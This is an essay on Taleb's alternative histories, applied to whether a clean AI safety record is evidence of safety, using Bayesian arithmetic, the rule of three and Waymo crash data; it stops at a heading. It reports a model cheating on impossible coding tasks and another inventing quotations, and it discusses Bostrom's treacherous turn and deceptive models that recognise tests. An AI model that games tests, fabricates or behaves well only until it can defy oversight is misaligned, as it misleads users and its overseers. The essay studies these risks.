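# Taleb's alternative histories and the argument that AI has been fine so far

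## What Taleb meant by alternative histories

Alternative histories are the courses that events could have taken from the same starting point, including the one they did take. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American options trader turned probability researcher, used the idea in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a book about people who mistake luck for skill. He argued that the quality of a decision depends on all of its alternative histories, so the one outcome that happened is a poor guide to how good the decision was.

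People now use the idea to answer an argument about artificial intelligence that one could call "fine so far". Companies have released increasingly capable AI systems for years while critics warned of catastrophe, and no catastrophe has happened. People who make the argument conclude that the systems are safe and the companies know what they are doing.

### The tycoon's offer

In the 2007 edition of *Fooled by randomness*, Taleb starts from what he calls a platitude, that one should judge a performance in war, politics, medicine or investment by "the costs of the alternative", meaning what would have followed had history gone differently. His example is Russian roulette, which a comrade of his died playing during the Lebanese war, when they were in their teens.

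In Taleb's example, an eccentric tycoon offers a man $10 million to put a revolver to his head, with one bullet in its six chambers, and pull the trigger. The pull has six possible histories, all equally likely. In five of them the man gets rich and in one he dies. Only one of the six happens, and if the man is lucky, other people see only someone with $10 million. In the passage that Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories* reprints, a journalist praises the winner, and his family, friends and neighbours may take him as a role model. None of them has looked at the source of the money, which Taleb calls the generator. Here the generator is the revolver with its bullet. Taleb uses the word again in *The Black Swan* (2007), where he writes that people see the events that come out of history but never "what's inside the box" (reproduced on the quotation site WIST,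 2025).

Taleb next supposes that a 25-year-old plays once a year until the age of fifty. Each round leaves him alive with probability 5/6, or about 83%. If he spins the cylinder before every pull, the rounds are independent, and his chance of surviving all 25 is

(5/6)^25 ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1%. Start with 1,000 such players and about ten reach fifty, each with $250 million. The other 990 are dead. All ten survivors have a perfect record over 25 rounds, and all ten still face a one-in-six chance of death if they play again. An interviewer who met only these ten could write down their habits and maxims and learn nothing about the gun.

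Taleb draws from this what he calls an alternative accounting. Ten million dollars from Russian roulette buys the same goods as ten million from a career in dentistry, but he values it less because it depends more on chance. If both lives were run again, the dentist would probably end up in about the same place, while someone who played every year would die early 99 times in 100. Taleb acknowledges that the idea is old. Leibniz wrote of possible worlds from which God selected one, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu built their models on "states of nature".

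### A revolver with a thousand chambers

Taleb thinks real life is nastier than Russian roulette for two reasons, which the investment blog Safal Niveshak quotes. First, the bullet comes up rarely in real life, as if the revolver had hundreds or even thousands of chambers, and after a few dozen tries the player forgets about it, under "a numbing false sense of security". Second, "one does not observe the barrel of reality", whereas anyone who can multiply and divide by six can work out the risk in Russian roulette.

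The same arithmetic as before shows how much the extra chambers change.

| Chambers | Chance of surviving 25 pulls | Survivors out of 1,000 players | Pulls after which death is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 78% | 778 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 975 | 693 |

With six chambers, 990 deaths make the risk obvious. With a thousand chambers, nearly everybody is alive and rich at fifty, and their success looks like ordinary competence. After three dozen pulls, a player can easily make the mistake of forgetting the bullet, because 96% of players survive that many.

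### What the argument leaves open

Taleb's argument allows gambling, as long as the gambler also counts the history that ends badly. A reasonable person might knowingly accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death by pulling the trigger of the thousand-chamber revolver once for $10 million.

In later work, Taleb does want to prohibit some risks outright, but only a narrow class of them. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve prohibition for "ruin", a loss from which a system cannot recover, and only where it threatens society as a whole. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local and bounded harms, and largely let individuals decide whether to risk their own ruin. They are strict about ruin partly because anyone who keeps accepting a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it will eventually be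 ruined with probability 1. They also treat ruin as an infinite harm, an assumption the roulette story doesn't need.

Taleb does treat outcomes as some evidence. Kozinski, in a review also titled *Fooled by Randomness*, quotes him as writing "I never said that every rich man is an idiot", only that without much more information he prefers to reserve judgement. Kozinski thought this position was too easy, because getting information takes time and money, opportunities pass while one waits for it, and ignoring the most obvious inference from the evidence can also be a mistake.

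Taleb's own practice is closer to Kozinski's view than his slogans suggest. In an interview with Ferriss (2023), *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, he asked whether his host would drink a glass of water if told there was "no evidence" of poison in it. Yet he also said that he was sceptical about the COVID vaccines at first and changed his mind after about a billion doses. He reasoned that a harm that takes years to appear on average still produces a few early cases, and that with so many people being watched so closely, somebody would have seen them. He also weighed the vaccine against the disease, which he thought was far more dangerous.

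He does not extend this to ruin. The 2014 paper rejects as invalid any argument that we can ignore ruin because it has not happened yet. The two positions are compatible because vaccine injuries would have appeared one person at a time, leaving plenty of people to count them and stop vaccinating.

### Judging a decision and estimating the odds

Judging whether a decision was good, given the odds the decision maker knew, is different from estimating the odds. In the tycoon's game everybody knows the odds, so the result adds no information, and the man who walks away rich made exactly as good or bad a decision as the man who died. When nobody knows the odds, results are evidence about them.

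The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) make the point with playing cards in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Drawing from a deck teaches a person something if they don't know its share of red cards, but nothing if they know the deck is an ordinary one and put each card back. They also say that an outsider who cannot tell what a decision maker knew may fairly take a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive others about what they knew.

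Their experiments ruled out these legitimate uses. Participants received all the relevant information that the decision maker had, along with the outcome. The outcome therefore should not have affected their ratings, but it did in all five experiments.

In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the higher figure applies to those who survive surgery, he would live 13.8 more years on average with the operation and 10 without it, so operating looks like the better choice. The students rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions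 0.70 higher on average when the outcome was better, although in nearly half of the pairs a student gave both versions the same rating. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

The second experiment repeated the result with 41 people and a finer scale. In the third, which came closest to Taleb's example, 40 people judged 16 choices between sums of money, with a fair roulette wheel settling every gamble. When a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. They also rated a choice higher when they learned that the rejected option would have paid badly. So when people were shown one alternative history, they judged the choice by that result as well, when they should have looked at the odds.

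In the fourth experiment, with 29 people, the bias also affected forecasts of a physician's future competence, but only by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The participants knew that the physician had recommended the surgery but had not performed it.

The fifth experiment involved both questions at once. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching after a red card is an error, because the card is evidence that the mystery deck is rich in reds. Switching after a black card is sensible. Of the students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of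 those who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students preferred the classmate who had switched in error and won to the one who had switched sensibly and lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a larger replication that supports the main finding, reported in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. But unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after success. Many people therefore seem willing to defend judging decisions by their results.

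In all of these cases, the researchers fixed the information in advance. Taleb recalled in an interview with Walker, *Meditations on Extremistan*, that he once made a related complaint to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which was that people in the real world don't know the odds and the payoffs, as people in Kahneman's world do. Baron and Hershey established that people read too much into results that carry no information, but their experiments mostly don't address how much to read into results that do carry some.

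### From the revolver to AI

Taleb's own comments on AI have been about share prices. In June 2023 he warned of a bubble in AI stocks, according to Business Insider (2023). In October 2024 he compared the boom to the dot-com era and suggested that today's leaders might lose out as the search engine AltaVista did to Google, according to investingLive's summary, *Taleb spoke with Bloomberg TV ICYMI*. In October 2026 he said that naive investors buy anything connected with AI, though the pioneers of a technology seldom make the money, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026). None of these remarks concerns catastrophe, and other people applied alternative histories to AI safety.

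In February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author of a leading AI textbook, accused governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He was speaking to the news agency AFP at a summit in New Delhi, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Russell's version differs from Taleb's in who could die. The tycoon's guest risks his own life for money he would keep, whereas the companies would take the profits while everyone shared the risk. Russell's complaint is therefore about consent and regulation as much as probability. He also told AFP that he believed each of the chief executives would like to "disarm", but that none could do so alone without losing ground to competitors and being removed by investors.

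Taleb's Russian roulette comparison works against "fine so far" if one already accepts that the risk is large. A company that releases a system with a one-in-six chance of disaster has decided badly, however well things turn out. But nobody has measured the odds for AI, and people who say "fine so far" are usually arguing that so many safe outcomes show the risk is small or nonexistent. Telling them not to judge a decision by its result does not answer that argument, because they are using the results to estimate the odds.

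## The case that a clean record is evidence of safety

The people who make this argument most carefully focus on how AI models behave in daily use and say little about catastrophe. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected it to be hard to build a general AI that does what its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. The language models of 2024 were weak, but they were general, and they mostly did what their users meant. They let people switch them off, even though they could explain what an off switch was for. They pursued long-term goals only if developers trained them to. By then, some participants in the debate were arguing that anyone who had expected trouble on these points should now think alignment is easier than they used to.

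The claim was modest. Its defenders granted that alignment might become very difficult at some higher level of intelligence, and asked only for a significant shift in opinion. They said they would not have drawn the same conclusion from the driverless cars of 2019. Those cars were fairly safe, but they could only drive, whereas language models were general in the ways that were supposed to make AI dangerous. They predicted that models would stay about as easy to correct over the next few years as they learned to act more independently.

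By November 2025, a bolder version of the argument held that alignment was happening by default. In the older theory, training an AI on an imperfect measure of what people want teaches it to value the wrong things, and more training makes this worse. Companies had since done much more of this training, yet their models had become better at following their developers' intentions. In one experiment, instructions that strongly discouraged misconduct reduced it to nearly 0%, and instructions that encouraged it raised it to nearly 100%, as one would expect if the models were trying to do what people wanted. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

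Critics answered with examples of everyday dishonesty. One model could not read a scanned document and made up quotations from it. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report that they were impossible. So nobody in this debate thought the record was spotless. The optimists argued that bad behaviour was rarer and easier to reduce than people had expected from the theory.

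### How much a safe outcome should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the shift. Suppose that a revolver is either empty or has one bullet in its six chambers, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone spins the cylinder and fires at a wall, and does this ten times without a bang. An empty revolver always produces that result. A loaded one produces it with probability (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The chance that the revolver is loaded is now

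(0.5 × 0.16) / (0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.14.

In this game, unlike the tycoon's, nobody knows whether the gun is loaded. Ten safe shots lower the probability that it is from 50% to 14%, so dismissing them as luck would ignore good evidence.

With a thousand chambers, however, a revolver loaded with one bullet will not fire in ten trigger pulls about 99% of the time. Ten pulls without a shot therefore lower the chance that it is loaded only from 50% to 49.7%.

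| Chambers | Chance it is loaded after 10 safe shots | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 47.5% | 26.8% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 49.7% | 47.5% | 26.9% |

About 1,820 safe shots with a thousand-chamber revolver provide as much evidence as ten with a six-chamber one. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against frequent dangers but almost no evidence against dangers that are rare compared with the length of the record.

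The conclusion also depends on a person's initial belief. Someone who was 90% sure at the outset that the six-chamber revolver was loaded should still be 59% sure after ten safe shots. That person and the one who went from 50% to 14% have both reasoned correctly, because each multiplied the odds of a bullet by the same 0.16.

People disagree about that multiplier in the case of alignment. Good behaviour favours the view that alignment is easy only to the extent that the opposite view predicted worse behaviour. The optimists think it did. Some of their opponents say they always expected an AI to follow instructions while it was too weak to gain anything by disobeying. If so, both views predicted roughly the record so far, and the multiplier is close to 1. The optimists reply that a model waiting for a better chance to disobey would probably have revealed this in its written reasoning, and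 that no one has caught a model planning a takeover there. This reply depends on how well people can tell what a model is planning by reading that reasoning.

The disagreement was narrower than it sounds, since one opponent accepted that language models were good news for the technical problem but still put the chance of disaster above 50%. The record seems to be strong evidence against the specific fear that any general AI would openly and frequently defy its users. That fear could be tested without a catastrophe, because such defiance would have shown up in ordinary use.

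### The rule of three

Often there are no two neat hypotheses to compare, only a run of safe outcomes and the question of how large the risk could still be. Suppose that a harm has the same probability p on each of n independent occasions. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

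n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

After n occasions without an event, the statisticians' rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the risk. If the true risk were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what one believed beforehand.

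Suppose, for illustration, that companies have released 100 AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. We could then say with 95% confidence that the risk was at most about 3% per release. If each release had carried a one-in-six risk, like the tycoon's revolver, the chance of 100 safe releases would have been about 1 in 80 million. Even with a 10% risk, it would have been only 1 in 38,000. The clean record is therefore strong evidence that the models released so far did not carry risks that large.

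But the record cannot exclude a risk of 3% per release, which would be appalling if the harm were the death of millions of people. Showing from the record alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per release would take 30,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 300 years at 100 releases a year.

### Releases or queries

An AI company could object that releases are the wrong thing to count. If each of those 100 models answered ten billion queries, that makes a trillion queries without a catastrophe. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in a trillion on the chance of a catastrophe per query.

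Most of the improvement is only apparent. If the next model also answers ten billion queries, a risk of 3 in a trillion per query adds up to 3% for the whole model, which is where the calculation started. A risk target also needs a unit. A risk of 1 in 10,000 might be tolerable per release, but per query it would mean about a million catastrophes from a single model.

Counting queries and counting releases give different answers once the amount of use changes. If the next model answers a hundred billion queries, the bound per query allows a risk of up to 26%, while the bound per release is still 3%. Counting queries can also be more encouraging. If a new model answers a billion queries in its first week, a company that counts queries can conclude something about the second week, while someone who counts releases would say that the first trial is still going on.

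Whether each query counts as a separate test of safety depends on where the danger comes from. If the fear is that a user will one day get help with a weapon, each attempt is a new chance of failure, so it makes sense to count attempts. If the fear is that training has given a model bad goals, the crucial event happened once, before anyone used the model, and a billion queries mostly test the same result repeatedly. In terms of Taleb's Russian roulette, people disagree about whether the cylinder is spun at every query or only when a company trains a new model.

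Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) define an "execution" as any set of actions that an assessor can treat as a unit of operation, such as the response to a single input or everything the software does over a mile of road. They then consider what happens if executions are not independent. A driverless car that meets a sudden change in conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and software that has corrupted its own memory may keep failing until someone resets it.

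In the kind of model they use, each run depends on the one before, which can greatly change how much a clean record shows. If a system fails in 1% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is about 1 in 23,000, so a record that long would be strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But if a failed run leads to another failed run 99% of the time, failures come in long streaks. The chance of 1,000 successes in a row is then about 89%, even though the overall failure rate is still 1%, so the same record is almost no evidence of a lower rate.

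Salako and Zhao found that under some starting beliefs, further success eventually makes a cautious assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough. They also found cases in which a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with some. This can happen because an unbroken run of successes leaves open the possibility that failures come in streaks and that no streak has started yet. A few isolated failures would be evidence against that.

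### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

A safety record is stronger evidence for driverless cars than for any other kind of AI, because people agree on a sensible unit, the mile, and can compare the cars with human drivers.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

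That was the best case, because it assumed nobody died. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Measuring less serious events takes far less driving, since people report about 70 times as many injuries as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

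These calculations leave out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge by using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible death rate, and hardly anybody can justify so many numbers. When the data contain few or no deaths, the answer may depend mostly on made-up numbers. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the set of probabilities that is least favourable to the car while still fitting those beliefs.

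In the main example, an assessor is 90% confident, from simulations and checks on the car's backup systems, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car is only just worse than a human, since that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. This leaves two possibilities, as with the revolver. To reach 95% confidence that the car is good, the odds only have to roughly double, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, and 69 million miles without a death are enough for that.

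An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must grow 171-fold to reach 95%. That takes 476 million clean miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether the same clean record is enough, because they judge the engineering evidence from before the first mile differently.

The method also requires many more miles once the data include deaths. With 43 deaths, and even with the 90% starting confidence, Zhao and colleagues would require 79 billion miles to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method. A new version of the software may also need further driving. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the new one still needs about 19 million miles of its own.

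### What Waymo has measured

By June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is close to the 275 million in RAND's test, but the test also allowed no deaths. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about them.

Waymo has a measured crash rate, which is a different kind of evidence and, for most purposes, a better one. Its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars were involved in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58.

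With 180 crashes to count, researchers can estimate the rate directly rather than infer it from an absence of crashes. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, 180 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 15%, and the gap between Waymo and human drivers is far larger than that.

The choice of unit can again make the comparison misleading. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles, with a car outside its fleet, has done as well as the two humans, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash per 200 miles. In the United States, the human rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

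The company also raises its injury figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also down by 82%, and Waymo made no such adjustment there, so that result does not depend on it. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found a similar pattern, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

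The result holds for the roads where Waymo collected the data. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because its cars have driven too little on them.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after its cars drove into stretches closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents, in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered active work zones. The company recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It began restoring the service in late July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

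The problem came back, and on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly entered work zones and that one had tried to pass police holding back traffic. Within a week Waymo had suspended freeway rides nationwide.

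None of this contradicts the 82%, because the comparison did not cover the road conditions that the software handled badly. A car that drives into a closed work zone appears in the injury figures only if somebody gets hurt. Road works are common, so the fault appeared within months of the first public rides. A fault that caused a disaster once in a billion miles would probably not have appeared yet, on freeways or anywhere else.

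## The case that a clean record says little about what comes next

Waymo's cars had a good record on city streets but ran into trouble when the company sent them onto freeways. AI companies make a bigger change, because they replace the system itself every few months. People who distrust the clean record can mostly accept what it shows about past models but doubt that it carries over to the next one.

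### The drug that was safe at 500 mg

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this doubt with a story in "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). A patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when something will happen at an unknown point, saying "maybe it will happen now" is not a failed prediction each time it doesn't happen. He was responding in part to the complaint that AI safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 computing operations, then 10^24, then 10^25, and had been wrong each time.

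The story is persuasive partly because every drug is poisonous at some dose, so the doctor knows a deadly dose exists and only has to guess what it is. With AI, people disagree about whether there is a deadly dose at all, and some of Alexander's readers complained that his examples assumed there is one.

The arithmetic can allow for that doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI becomes dangerous at one of the next ten steps in capability, each equally likely, and a 10% chance that it never does. Every step then starts with a 9% chance of being the one. After five safe steps, 45% remains for the other five steps and 10% for there being no threshold, which makes 55% in all. So

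chance that a threshold exists = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

chance that the next step crosses it = 0.09 / 0.55 ≈ 16%.

| Safe steps so far | Chance that a threshold exists | Chance that the next step crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 8 | 64% | 32% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

The optimist is right that every safe step makes the danger less likely to exist, but the pessimist is also right that the next step is riskier than the last one was. Russian roulette works the same way if nobody spins the cylinder between pulls. Each click uses up an empty chamber, so a player who knows there is a bullet faces a risk of 1 in 6, then 1 in 5, then 1 in 4.

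A person can also reason correctly about this and still move further from the truth for a long time. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* gave the example of travelling towards a possible waterfall. Each mile without a waterfall is a reason to think one less likely, but if there is one at the very end, the traveller's beliefs have been getting less accurate the whole way.

The rising risk in the table depends on the assumption that the threshold, if there is one, lies within ten steps. Suppose instead that, if AI can become dangerous at all, each new step has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, however many safe steps came before. The risk of the next step still starts at 9%, but after five safe steps it falls to 8.4%. Under this assumption the optimist is right on both counts, but only barely. We can't tell from the number of safe steps which assumption is closer to reality.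 For that we would need an independent reason to think a threshold is near, such as knowing what a model must be able to do before it becomes dangerous.

The value of a clean record also depends on whether problems produce early signs. One reader pointed out that an old man whose doctors find no cancer is unlikely to die of cancer next month, regardless of the mortality rate for men his age. If dangerous AI would produce early symptoms, their absence at step five is good evidence about step six, but Alexander's patient had no symptoms at 500 mg.

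### A different kind of system

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from 2023, goes further than Alexander. It argues that the old warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as generally capable as a person, concerned systems that can plot in private towards their own goals, as people can. Language models don't do this, the post says, so their good behaviour shows only that they are not the systems people feared. It compares studying them to learn about AGI with studying gorilla brains to win a philosophical argument against a human, and holds that neither helps much.

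The post's specific worry is that a researcher could correctly conclude that present models are safe, then later remove a limitation in the design without noticing that the safety depended on it. Because the new system looks like the old one with a small tweak, nobody checks again whether it is safe.

A commenter on the post objected that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because researchers could learn a lot about later models from careful experiments on current ones. But the commenter agreed with the narrower claim that the absence of catastrophic behaviour in ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems. The post's author admitted that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it. Both accepted the narrower claim, which is the one that matters for the "fine so far" argument.

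The post also predicted that language models would stay harmless at any size, because the property that kept them safe also kept them from doing anything scientifically interesting. The claim about science no longer holds, since systems built on language models now do original mathematics. By the post's reasoning, language models should also have stopped being safe. If they haven't, their safety and their limited ability had different causes, and the record of recent models is better evidence than the post allowed. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, make it harder to say whether language models are still safe.

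### What carries over when software changes

Reliability engineers have worked on an easier version of this problem for decades, and under certain conditions they accept a past record as evidence about future use. For components that must meet the two strictest safety levels, Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a recommendation of a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment, along with detailed records of even minor changes. AI companies could easily supply the hours, but the requirement on changes would be harder to meet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, while AI developers keep retraining their systems and connecting them to new tools.

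*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns engineers against simply adding a new system's data to the old system's record, because the result looks more precise than it is. It recommends using expert judgement to estimate how much the change from the old system affected reliability. The uncertainty in that estimate will often outweigh what the engineers learned from the old data.

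Suppose an assessor is 95% confident from a model's record that it is safe enough, and 90% confident that an update leaves it no less safe. If the two judgements are independent, the old record supports about 86% confidence (0.95 × 0.9) that the updated model is safe enough. After five such updates with no new evidence, that confidence falls to about 56%.

Safe operation before a change can still support claims about the new version, according to research described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). It can do so if the assessor has grounds for believing that the change was an improvement, or was already fairly confident that the software had no faults. That is why the updated driverless car in the earlier example needed fewer miles of its own. The paper also describes "confidence bootstrapping",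 in which a company starts with a small deployment and uses its safe operation to justify a larger one.

So someone has to show that the new version is no worse, and for AI models that is an open question with every release. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, with the clearest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). Nine pairs is a small sample, and breaking a rule in a test scenario is far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, an assessor would be overconfident to be 90% sure that a new model is no worse just because it is the successor.

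*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes the same complaint about safety cases, the structured arguments that companies write to justify a release. It argues that without strict control of changes, evidence about one version gives no guarantee about a slightly different one. Its example is CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. CrowdStrike's earlier updates were some evidence about the next one, but no substitute for testing it.

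### Good behaviour as a strategy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that, unlike Alexander's drug, might hide the harm it could do. While it is weak, it would keep a clean record on purpose by cooperating, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

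The AI start-up Mechanize rejects this reasoning in an essay that S.K. reposted with critical comments. Mechanize gives the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, which is consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone. Mechanize considers the poisoning theory implausible without specific evidence of a plot, and says the same of the theory that AI models are secretly malicious. S.K. gives the pessimists' usual reply, that existing models are too weak to gain anything by acting on bad intentions.

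The cookie comparison works because people have met many colleagues and know that poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has similar experience with AI systems that could get away with causing harm. But Mechanize is right that deception isn't likely just because it's possible, and the treacherous turn argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is.

Passing a test is evidence that a model is not deceptive only if a deceptive model might fail it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding its aims. If such a model would pass every test, then a thousand clean tests leave the estimate at 20%. If each test has an independent 5% chance of catching it, fifty clean tests lower the estimate to about 2%. But the tests may not be independent. A model that can recognise one test will probably recognise most of them, and then fifty clean results provide little more evidence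 than one.

### Histories without observers

If an AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) showed how this kind of effect can bias estimates of the risk from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The paper lists AI among the man-made risks to humanity but is mainly about natural ones.

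Ćirković and his co-authors give an example in which an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand alternative histories, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive in 50 of them. That leaves 550 histories with survivors, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no one would ever find one in the record. For events of that kind, the paper concludes, we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

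Others disagree, including the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* and the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves out the evidence that anyone is alive at all. Suppose there are a thousand worlds in which each generation has a 50% chance of being wiped out, and a thousand in which the chance is 1%. After ten generations, about one of the dangerous worlds still has people in it, compared with about 904 of the safer ones. People who find themselves alive then have good reason to think their world is one of the safer ones.

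Thomas argues for this with two characters. Jack lives on Earth and would never have been born if an eruption had ended life there. Jill lives safely on Mars and has followed events on Earth. She could have seen life there end but didn't, so she can infer that fatal eruptions are rare, much as she could learn about a coin by watching it land. Jack knows the same history. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should draw the same conclusion.

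The factor of 5.5 comes from looking at only half of the evidence. Suppose Jack knows that no eruption has been fatal but hasn't yet checked how many there were. He should already expect very few. If he then learns that eruptions happened in one generation out of 11, he should raise his estimate. Taken alone, that frequency would suggest a true rate of one in two, but because he starts from a low estimate, he ends up at about one in 11, matching the record. Thomas expects some philosophers to resist the argument because it takes a side in a dispute about how people should reason when they don't know which of many possible people they are.

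His reply also applies to Taleb's roulette players. The interviewer who met the ten survivors learned nothing about the gun because he had chosen them for being alive. If he had picked ten players at random when they were 25 and found all ten alive at 50, he could have been nearly certain that their revolvers were empty.

Thomas seems to be right, and if so, the anthropic shadow is the weakest reason to distrust AI's record. The rule of three still limits what a run of safe releases can show, but the fact that an extinction would have left nobody to record it is no reason to discount those releases further.

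### The shuttle's safety factor

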